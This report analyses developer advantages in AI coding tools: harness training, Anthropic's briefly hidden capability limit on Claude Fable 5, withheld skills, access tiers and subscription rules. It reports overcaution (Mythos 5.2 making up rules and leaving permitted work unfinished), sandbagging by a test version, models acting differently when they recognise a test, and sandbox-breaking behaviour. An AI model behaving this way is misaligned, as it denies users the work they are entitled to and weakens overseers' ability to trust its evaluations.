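A developer can also train a model to use the developer's own harness. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* says that the model "has been trained to excel at" the format of apply_patch, the tool Codex uses to edit files, and strongly recommends that builders use the same version. Other custom tools can work, but OpenAI warns that they need more tuning.

Experiments on open models show that performance can drop sharply outside the harness a model trained with. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the harness they had trained with and 19.0–28.0% in a different one. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model can come to depend on the format of tool calls, the order in which the harness presents earlier messages, and the points at which it prompts the model to reflect or stop.

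Training on several harnesses reduces the problem. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained one model in a harness called ZeroClaw, which raised its score in Codex from 12.2% to 16.8%. A second model, trained in ZeroClaw, Codex and a third harness, scored 32.5% in Codex. Developers of leading models may already train on a wide range of tools. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks. This suggests that the model doesn't depend heavily on those tools, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate dependence.

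An outside developer can copy a tool format but not the model's training. Cursor (2025) describes how, with OpenAI's help, it brought its tools and prompts closer to those of Codex for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example by naming tools after shell commands the model had been trained on. In Cursor's own tests, discarding the saved reasoning cut the performance of GPT-5-Codex by 30%. A tester can measure the value of a format by adding only apply_patch to the outside tool and repeating the tasks.

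### Other causes, and what outsiders could copy

Caching mainly affects cost and speed, but it can change the score if the test limits spending or time. Rate limits can also change the score, because an outside tool that has to wait may run out of time. Testers should record these waits separately. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, and said that a developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which an outsider can't easily do.

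Silent updates can invalidate a test that lasts for weeks. Someone who tested an outside tool in February 2026 and Claude Code in late March could have blamed the harness design for the effects of the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, which Anthropic had not yet fixed. Testers should keep each program at the same version throughout, alternate between the tools, and run the same small set of tasks at the beginning and end.

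| Possible cause of a lead | Could an outsider copy it if told? |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool formats | Yes |
| Reasoning effort, saved reasoning and compaction | Yes, if the API offers the same settings |
| Caching | Mostly, by keeping the start of the prompt unchanged and using the API's cache |
| Higher rate limits or reserved hardware | Only if the developer sells them |
| Training on the developer's harness | No, although copying the harness may capture some of the benefit |
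| Data from the product's users | No |

User data is the hardest advantage to measure, because no test can remove its effect from a model already trained on it. Outside builders have user data too. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor studies real usage and, when it gets a model early, spends weeks adapting its harness. But if the model is closed-weight, Cursor can use what it learns only to adjust the software around it. The model's developer can also train the next version on data from its own product, where its terms allow.

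## Capabilities withheld from outside users

A developer can also deliberately weaken a model for certain kinds of work. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and for about two days it gave customers weaker answers without marking them.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It was the first model from Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class, that any customer could use. In the launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

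The system card described a fourth safeguard that the launch post did not mention. It applied to requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic has since replaced this paragraph of the system card, but Willison (2026) copied the original onto his blog on 10 June.

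The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also quotes the original text, in which Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic gave prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of how it might weaken an answer.

**Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives. For instance, the server could add an instruction to stay general and leave out working code. The user would not see this instruction, just as Codex users don't see the system message that OpenAI's server adds.

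**A steering vector** changes the model's calculations while it is answering. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Engineers can record activations during vague answers and during thorough ones, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation (vague) − average activation (thorough)

The server then adds a multiple of v to the activation h at a chosen layer:

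h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the answer further towards vagueness. Neither the prompt nor the weights change.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In LoRA, the best-known version, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A server can apply the add-on to flagged requests only.

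None of these methods would change the model's name or a hash of its main weights. To prove by attestation that no such limit exists, a developer would also have to cover the add-ons and the code around the model.

### The objections and Anthropic's answer

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Customers can switch to another model after a refusal, but if they get a deliberately weakened answer, they pay full price for it and may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an "under the table fashion". In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov contrasted the hidden limit with Anthropic's published ban on using Claude to build competing products.

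Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the view that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, took it to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

Jeremy Howard made the most specific argument, writing that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that cancer and Alzheimer's researchers would also lose help. His complaint is partly about a different safeguard, the biology classifier, which was broad but visible from the start.

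Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the company's reasons. Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, a risk it had raised in a report that February. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted technical enforcement because some people would ignore the terms. It also said it was uncertain how severe the risks were.

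The worry about other developers is a good reply to Howard if Anthropic's safeguards really are better than theirs. The worry about the overall pace is not a good reply, because Anthropic's research also adds to it.

None of these reasons requires secrecy. A plausible reason for secrecy is that people who see a block can reword the request until it gets through. But the same is true of requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had chosen to make those blocks visible.

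On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguard visible. It warned that its classifiers might block harmless requests more often while it refined them. The system card's changelog records the new description on 11 June.

### What remained

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) now answers flagged requests, and users see a notice naming the model. In the API, the server blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Customers can write code to retry with another model or opt in to an automatic fallback on Anthropic's server.

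Access differs slightly between the apps and the API. An app user gets an answer from Opus in cases where a builder who has not set up the fallback gets none, but the builder has more control over what happens next.

The visible version caused problems for evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with the older model's work. Some evaluators wanted to measure Fable 5 alone, and others what a customer would get, including refusals and fallbacks. These can give quite different scores, so evaluators should say which they measured when they publish a score.

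How much a user loses in a fallback depends on the work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The loss from a fallback to Opus 4.8 would probably be smaller, since that model is newer than Opus 4.6. METR's task was also far more modest than the work Anthropic meant to restrict.

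Outsiders had little time to test either model. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both on 12 June after a US export-control directive. It later restored access.

### Why random requests miss the rule

If a hidden rule affects a share p of requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0003, this reaches 95% at

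n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

A tester would therefore need about 10,000 random requests. The 250-request fingerprint test distinguishes different models well, but it would have had only a 7% chance of including any affected requests.

Even then, the tester has met a case but not recognised it, because one disappointing answer in 10,000 looks like any other. Suppose the rule cuts the success rate on affected requests from 70% to 40%. The average success rate over all requests then falls by 0.009 percentage points, and the tester would need about 400 million requests per channel for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

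The figure of 10,000 is also based on the assumptions that the test requests resemble Fable 5's real traffic and that "traffic" means requests. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from very few organisations, so most testers' requests would not have been representative, and testers outside those organisations could have found nothing even after months of testing. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the rule would have weakened at least 30% of their requests.

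### Testing for a suspected rule

Testing for a specific suspected rule takes far fewer requests. The tester writes pairs of tasks that need similar skills. In each pair, only one task should trigger the rule. One task might ask for software that splits the training of a large language model over 1,000 chips, while the control task asks for software that splits a weather simulation over the same chips. The tester also gives both tasks to a model without the rule, because the AI development task may simply be harder.

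Suppose the results look like this:

| | Control tasks solved | AI-development tasks solved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 25 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 of 200 (55%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 5 points |

Fable 5's drop is 20 points larger than Opus 4.8's. The standard error of that difference is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 200) ≈ 0.069

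The result, from 800 answers, is about 2.9 standard errors, with p around 0.004. A useful follow-up is to keep the task identical and change only its stated purpose, for example from a classroom exercise to a frontier model. If the quality then falls, a difference in difficulty can't be the cause.

However, the tester has to know which subject to test. In June, a paragraph in the system card named the subject of the rule. Without it, a tester would have had to guess the subject from a very long list of possibilities and correct for every failed guess.

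Grading is also difficult because judging whether a pretraining pipeline will work on thousands of chips takes time and expertise, and most people with that expertise work for companies that Anthropic regards as competitors. Small tasks are easier to grade but may not trigger the rule. A classifier might also consider a whole conversation or an account's history, giving a tester with a new account better answers than a real AI laboratory would get. The terms against developing competing models also leave little room for a realistic test without Anthropic's agreement.

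The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's scoring system judged that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction, so the figure is a reason for caution but can't be used to correct test results.

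An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by sending identical prompts to the model with and without the rule, but only the developer can grant access to the version without it.

### Limits built in during training

By November Anthropic was also limiting what its models learned. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that during training the company had restrained gains in some skills that could speed up AI development. These included improving language model architectures and optimising accelerator kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on AI chips. Anthropic said the new model was about as good as Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that the changes had not affected related skills such as agentic coding.

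Unlike a classifier, which affects only the requests it flags, a limit in the weights affects everyone who uses them, including the vetted customers of Mythos 5.2. No request triggers the limit, so there is no event to notify users about. A tester could check whether the model has improved less at kernel optimisation than at other kinds of programming since the previous model. That pattern would be consistent with a deliberate limit, but models often improve unevenly without one. Outsiders know about this limit because Anthropic disclosed it.

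Anthropic also had a version that was better at the restrained skills. In his review of the new system card, thezvi quotes a statement that METR tested an early version, called "Model 3 Early", that was stronger at AI research than the released model. METR thought this version was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain.

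Testing the stronger version is the cautious way to judge danger, but METR's result probably overstates the released model's skill at AI research, which matters to a builder deciding what to buy. If METR ran the same tasks on both versions, the difference in scores would show how much Anthropic had withheld. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's existing tests of public models on such skills.

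Such a comparison would have to rule out refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic encountered signs of both in June, when a version of Mythos 5 without safety training sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of risky biology tasks. The company did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. Whether Fable 5.2 is withholding a skill or lacks it matters because different prompts or a little more training can sometimes bring back a withheld skill, while teaching a model a skill it never acquired takes much more work.

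thezvi suspects another motive for the limit. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the company's rate of progress, and he finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to stay under it. However, he also reports that the day after the release, Anthropic declared in an update to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models. If avoiding the threshold was the aim, the limit gained Anthropic very little.

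### Complaints of sabotage in November

In late November, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. The complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Company representative Edwin Arbus denied the accusation on 28 November and called June's hidden safeguard a mistake.

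The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives Arbus's explanation that, during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is able and allowed to do. Arbus said Anthropic had seen this in its own work, and in models without the recent training changes, including Opus 5.5.

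The system card supports part of this. On open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-level sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-level sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changes to the instructions and the harness reduced early stops. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) argues that such failures can look like sabotage to a user.

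Over-caution seems the more likely explanation for most of the complaints, since they extended beyond AI research and the problem also appeared in Anthropic's tests. It doesn't explain all of them, because Anthropic had admitted to limiting some research skills, and someone working on chip kernels could encounter both problems in one session. Matched tasks would also help here. Over-caution should produce unfinished work at similar rates in AI research and in fields such as chemistry or economics, while a targeted limit should produce weaker results mainly in AI research. Opus 5.5 is a convenient comparison because it lacked the new training changes.

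Arbus asked affected users to send Anthropic their session ID, which Claude Code shows when they type /status. Anthropic can then look up the cause, but users can't verify its answer themselves.

### One model in two tiers

Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos, the less restricted version, for defensive security or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

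The tiers make no difference for most work. At the June launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic said the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a bigger drop for cybersecurity than for biology.

The difference is large for security work. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5.5, answers instead. An unnamed security company told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

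A company can also benefit from Mythos by buying Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the problems. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models already described this arrangement in September.

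A company that sells a rival scanner but is not in the programme can build only on Fable, and the classifiers may send its most important requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic can sell Mythos-level scanning to any Enterprise customer, verified or not. This publicly documented arrangement is one of the clearest cases of privileged access by a developer's own product.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for it. A scanner can act as a safeguard by limiting what its users ask and what they get back. Someone who receives a list of flaws in their own code can do less harm than someone who can ask Mythos for anything.

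That argument would apply equally to a rival's scanner with the same restrictions. An inventory should therefore record whether a verified company may serve Mythos's findings to unverified customers, how long verification takes, and whether Anthropic accepts direct competitors. It should also record how Claude Security checks that customers have a right to the code they scan, because a thief could use it to scan stolen code.

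### Comparable tiers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also reserves its strongest security models for selected organisations. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentions that the security company Palo Alto Networks had early access to both GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Daybreak members' early access to GPT-6 Astra was a similar arrangement, but short-lived.

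In Google's best-known example, from August 2025, the company gave a small group of mathematicians the version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Subscribers to its top plan got a faster variant that Google rated at bronze level. The stronger version could take hours to solve a problem, so the cost of running it is enough to explain the difference in access.

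### Models that never leave the company

Every developer has models that it hasn't released yet, including some that it doesn't intend to release. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed two models that it kept for internal use. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable and for internal use only.

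The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, it led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared Model 2 and Model 3 Early with public models of the same date on METR's graph of the index, and read a gap of 1.6–1.7 points for each. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

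Anthropic's staff therefore had a model with a small lead in general ability and a much larger one in building AI. thezvi suggests several good reasons for keeping it internal: it could be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to other developers. The index fits the first reason best, because a model trained for a few internal jobs would show this pattern, but it doesn't rule out the others.

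Outsiders would probably not have known that Model 2 existed without Anthropic's report. A developer's access matrix should have a column for models like it, even if most of the column is blank.

### Telling safety from commercial advantage

Anthropic gives two safety reasons for withholding capabilities: misuse, such as attacks on computer systems or the design of dangerous viruses, and racing, in which developers push each other to build stronger systems before anyone can make them safe. A commercial motive would explain much of the same conduct, since a company loses nothing by refusing to help its competitors. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi accepts that safety and commercial motives were probably both present in June and considers both legitimate, but objects to the hiding.

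Some kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

| Evidence | More likely with a safety motive | More likely with a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Careful outsiders who want the capability | They can apply, even if they compete | The developer refuses competitors, however careful |
| The developer's own staff | Limits or close monitoring for the same work | Free use |
| Customers of the developer's own product | The same checks as a rival's customers | Easier access without a technical reason |
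| Scope of the restriction | Follows tests of dangerous skills | Follows the list of competing businesses |
| Records from before the decision | Risk assessments | Estimates of lost sales or a shorter lead |

The evidence mostly supports a safety motive for the cybersecurity and biology restrictions. Anthropic tested for these dangers before release, and outside bodies including the UK AI Security Institute tried to break its safeguards. Vetted organisations can get the restrictions lifted at no extra charge. The exception for Claude Security weakens the case for a safety motive, and Anthropic could address this by publishing the conditions under which a rival product would qualify.

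For AI development, the evidence about Anthropic's motive is mixed. Anthropic had described the risk publicly four months before the launch, so it did not invent the reason to answer its critics. But the trusted access it announced in June was for cybersecurity and biology, with no equivalent for AI developers that have good safeguards. A heading in the system card also calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which is weak evidence but suggests how some people inside the company thought of them. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid speeding up other developers, which fits either motive.

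The limits on Fable 5.2 could be the best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company gave up capabilities it could have sold, but that depends on whether its own researchers accept the same limits by using the released version. If they kept Model 3 Early or moved to a stronger model, the limits apply only to outsiders, as Howard complained in June. thezvi identifies the internal model in METR's assessment as the later Model 4, which suggests that staff were not confined to the version customers got. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing which models its researchers use for kernel and architecture work, and what monitoring applies to them.

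## Subscriptions that work only in the developer's own tools

Claude Code can have a price advantage over a rival tool even when both run the same Claude model with the same safeguards. For most of 2026, Claude subscribers could use their monthly plan in Claude Code but were not permitted to use it in some outside tools, where they had to pay by the token for the same work.

### Flat plans and login tokens

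API customers pay for every token, while subscribers pay a fixed sum, such as $200 a month, and can use the model up to set limits, which Anthropic has usually applied per five-hour session and per week. Someone who gets close to those limits can use far more than $200 worth of tokens at API prices. VentureBeat quotes a Hacker News commenter who thought a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 through the API.

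Subscribers sign in through OAuth rather than with an API key. OAuth is a standard way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The subscriber signs in on the developer's own page, and the developer's server then issues the program a login token, which the program sends with each request. The server can record which application it issued the token to and refuse the token if a different program sends it. This check happens before the request reaches the model, so the same model weights can serve both subscription and API requests.

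### The dispute over Claude plans

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began refusing subscription logins from third-party harnesses. Some of these, including the open-source coding tool OpenCode, had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's server as Claude Code. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), a developer's blog post, they stopped working for subscribers overnight and returned an error message saying the login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". API keys still worked.

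Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that the block was deliberate. He also admitted that Anthropic's abuse filters had banned some accounts by mistake, and said the company was reversing those bans. The same week, staff at the rival developer xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor, but VentureBeat's sources called that a separate decision, based on Anthropic's terms against building competing products.

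About six weeks after the block, Anthropic made the rule explicit in updated terms, which allowed login tokens from Free, Pro and Max accounts only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai. Read literally, this excluded even the Agent SDK, Anthropic's own kit for building agents. Shihipar called the update "a docs clean up" that had caused confusion. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), he said Anthropic wanted to encourage local experiments with the kit, but businesses built on it needed an API key. Engineer's Codex quotes a reply from Anthropic that it would not cancel accounts. Subscribers therefore had strict terms but a lenient explanation from staff, much like users of the Codex endpoint that spring.

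OpenCode removed its Claude login on 19 March, after Anthropic sent it legal demands. On GitHub the change received 18 thumbs-up and 540 thumbs-down.

On 4 April Anthropic lifted the ban on using a Claude login in outside harnesses, but began charging subscribers for that work as "extra usage" on top of their plan. *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions* reproduces the company's email to customers, which said the change would apply to OpenClaw first and to other tools shortly after. Anthropic offered a one-time credit and, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*, full refunds. OpenClaw's creator, who was by then at OpenAI, said the timing was not a coincidence.

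In May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit, starting on 15 June, worth $20 on the Pro plan, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x. Anthropic would deduct usage from it at full API rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* called this a major reversal, and it left OpenClaw users better off than in April. But usage of the Agent SDK and claude -p, a command for running Claude Code from scripts, had until then counted towards the ordinary plan limits, and The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* pointed out that the credit was unlikely to cover as much work.

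The plan would also have affected people who used Claude Code itself inside another company's editor. The editor maker Zed told its users that Claude Code sessions in Zed would no longer draw on their subscription limits. The same sessions in Anthropic's own terminal program would still draw on those limits.

Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described replies to the announcement that accused Anthropic of "gaslighting", and reported that OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of free Codex use. Anthropic paused the change just before it was due to start. In The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms*, the company said it was working to fit the plan better to how people used Claude.

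### The rule in December 2026

Anthropic's current rule is spread over several pages, two of which seem to conflict. The June notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. *Log in to your Claude account* says that Anthropic may allow certain outside tools at its discretion and charge their use to usage credits, formerly called extra usage.

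The most likely explanation is that the June notice concerns apps built on the Agent SDK, which is how The Decoder described the paused plan, while harnesses with their own connection to Claude are still under the April rule. In July, three weeks after the pause, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) copied a warning from the coding agent Pi that subscribers would pay for outside harnesses by the token, which supports this explanation. An inventory should still grade the second and third rows of this table as partly inferred.

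| How someone uses Claude | What Anthropic allows |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, claude -p or the Agent SDK, signed in with their own plan | Counts against the plan's limits |
| An app built on the Agent SDK, on the subscriber's own login | Counts against the plan's limits |
| A separate harness such as Pi or OpenClaw, with a Claude login | At Anthropic's discretion, and it may charge usage credits |
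| Any tool, with an API key | Allowed, at API prices |
| A product for other people | Needs an API key; the builder may not offer a Claude login of its own |
| A platform that hosts unmodified Claude Code | Allowed, if each user signs in and pays Anthropic directly |
| A service that resells or shares a subscription | Prohibited |

The rows about outside products come from Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code. A company that wants to sell an app built on the SDK will find the second and fifth rows hard to reconcile, so it should get a written answer before relying on its customers' subscription plans. The ban on resale is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The Russian report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) dates the new wording to 12 November.

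Two changes in October had opposite effects on the price difference. Since 7 October, Team plans and the more expensive individual plans have included monthly API credits on top of their usual limits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x, and excludes the Pro plan. Subscribers can create an API key and presumably spend the credit in any tool that accepts an API key.

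On 30 October Anthropic renamed its $200-a-month Max 20x plan Ultra. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* reported that verified Ultra accounts no longer have a five-hour limit, only a weekly one. That makes the flat-rate plan more valuable for long tasks in Claude Code.

### Google and OpenAI

Google acted against the same practice a month after Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, between 12 and 14 February Google restricted the accounts of AI Ultra subscribers who had connected OpenClaw through their Google login, without warning them. This was harsher than Anthropic's block, which mostly stopped the requests and left the accounts alone. This evidence covers only February, so an access matrix for December needs a current statement from Google.

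OpenAI, by contrast, let customers use their ChatGPT subscriptions in outside coding tools. By January, one such tool, Roo Code, had instructions for signing in with ChatGPT Plus or Pro, and its use counted against the customer's plan. In response to Anthropic's block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that he would work with OpenAI on the same arrangement.

In September OpenAI made this an official product. Shipper (2026) reported in *Vibe Check* that Plus and Pro subscribers could use their plan's allowance with about 15 partners. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, the partner's tool must ask for permission to use the plan, separately from the login, and the customer can limit how much of the allowance it uses.

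OpenAI also restricts how its subscriptions are used. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex and ChatGPT team, responded to complaints about uneven Codex limits. IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reported that reselling or sharing subscriptions through a tool called sub2api triggers OpenAI's risk controls. Both companies therefore prohibit resale, but they differ on whether subscribers may use their own plans in third-party tools.

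### Are the reasons good enough?

Shihipar's main reason for the rule in January was that outside harnesses cause bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic can't properly diagnose, and that users then blame Claude. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain the rule, because Anthropic lets anyone run OpenCode with an API key, and a bug in OpenCode is just as hard to diagnose when the customer pays by the token.

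Computing cost is a better reason. A person might send a few hundred prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests and run all night. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, such use on a $200 plan would cost $1,000 to $5,800 a month at API prices. Plan limits cap each subscriber's usage in any tool, but Anthropic sets those limits assuming "ordinary, individual usage". Its costs therefore rise if outside tools lead many more subscribers to reach the cap.

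Claude Code can also run all night. In late 2025 developers popularised a technique, named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*, that feeds Claude's failures back to it until the code passes its tests. Anthropic released a plugin for it. If cost were the only concern, Anthropic could meter unattended work in every tool and leave people at a keyboard on the flat plan. The May proposal would have metered scripts that used Claude Code, but it would also have metered a person typing into Claude Code in Zed, another company's editor. For people at a keyboard, billing would therefore have depended on whose product they were using.

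The third reason is abuse, which is a real problem. Inc. Russia described the case of Grant De Swardt, a British consultant whose $200 plan kept running down in August when he wasn't using it. Anthropic found that someone had used a stolen session key to create Claude Code login tokens, and that an outside service was using his account to answer other people's requests. This justifies a ban on resale, but it only weakly supports tying logins to one application, because the stolen key was used to create tokens for the approved application. De Swardt complained that he could see only his total usage, not how much each session had used. An itemised record would help victims of theft and show how much each outside tool consumes.

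Critics call the restriction lock-in. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, described the January block as "very customer hostile" and accused Anthropic of trying to force developers into Claude Code. Invidious Musings argues that a captive audience lets Claude Code fall behind better harnesses. The programmer George Hotz predicted that people would change models instead, and OpenCode's deal with OpenAI made that easy, which weakens the lock-in complaint. The complaint about unequal terms is stronger because it applies even if customers can leave easily. A company that sells a coding tool on Claude has to buy tokens at API prices and compete with a product that doesn't charge its users that way.

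### How a flat plan can squeeze an outside builder

The following illustration uses the API prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The customers are invented. A heavy user sends 100 million tokens and gets 5 million back in a month, which costs an outside builder

100 × $8 + 5 × $40 = $1,000

The developer sells a flat plan for $200. All other customers cost the builder $60 each. If a share h of the builder's customers are heavy users, the average cost is

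1,000h + 60(1 − h)

If one customer in ten is a heavy user, the average token cost is $154 per customer. The builder can match the $200 plan and have $46 per customer left for staff and other expenses. If half are heavy users, the average rises to $530, and the builder loses $330 per customer at that price. It breaks even on tokens when about 15% of customers are heavy users.

Caching can change this result a great deal. Most of an agent's input is earlier conversation that the harness sends again at every step, and developers charge less for text that the server has already processed and stored. Suppose 90 million of the heavy user's 100 million input tokens are repeats, at a tenth of the normal price. The bill is then

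90 × $0.80 + 10 × $8 + 5 × $40 = $352

This ignores any charge for storing the text. The builder now breaks even when about 48% of its customers are heavy users.

| Share of heavy users | Average cost without caching | Average cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $154 | $89 |
| 15% | $201 | $104 |
| 50% | $530 | $206 |

Multiplying tokens by list prices could overstate an agent's cost almost threefold, so anyone who claims that a flat plan squeezes a particular company needs that company's actual bills.

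The developer also has lower costs than the builder. The builder pays the API price, which includes the developer's profit, while the developer pays for chips, electricity and staff. If serving a request cost a third of the list price, the uncached average of $530 would cost the developer $177. The developer would then earn $23 on a $200 plan, while the builder would lose $330. A low plan price therefore doesn't prove that the developer is selling at a loss. When computing power is scarce, however, each token used on a plan is one the developer can't sell at the API price, and that lost revenue adds to the plan's real cost. Anthropic gave limited capacity as a reason for the April change.

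The share of heavy users will probably rise above 10%, because a flat price attracts them. Someone who would pay $1,000 by the token saves $800 with a $200 plan, but someone who would pay $60 is better off with an API key or a cheaper plan. A builder that copies the $200 offer will therefore attract mostly heavy users. The developer's plan has the same problem, but the developer can tighten the limits or charge for some uses by the amount used, as Anthropic tried to do in May.

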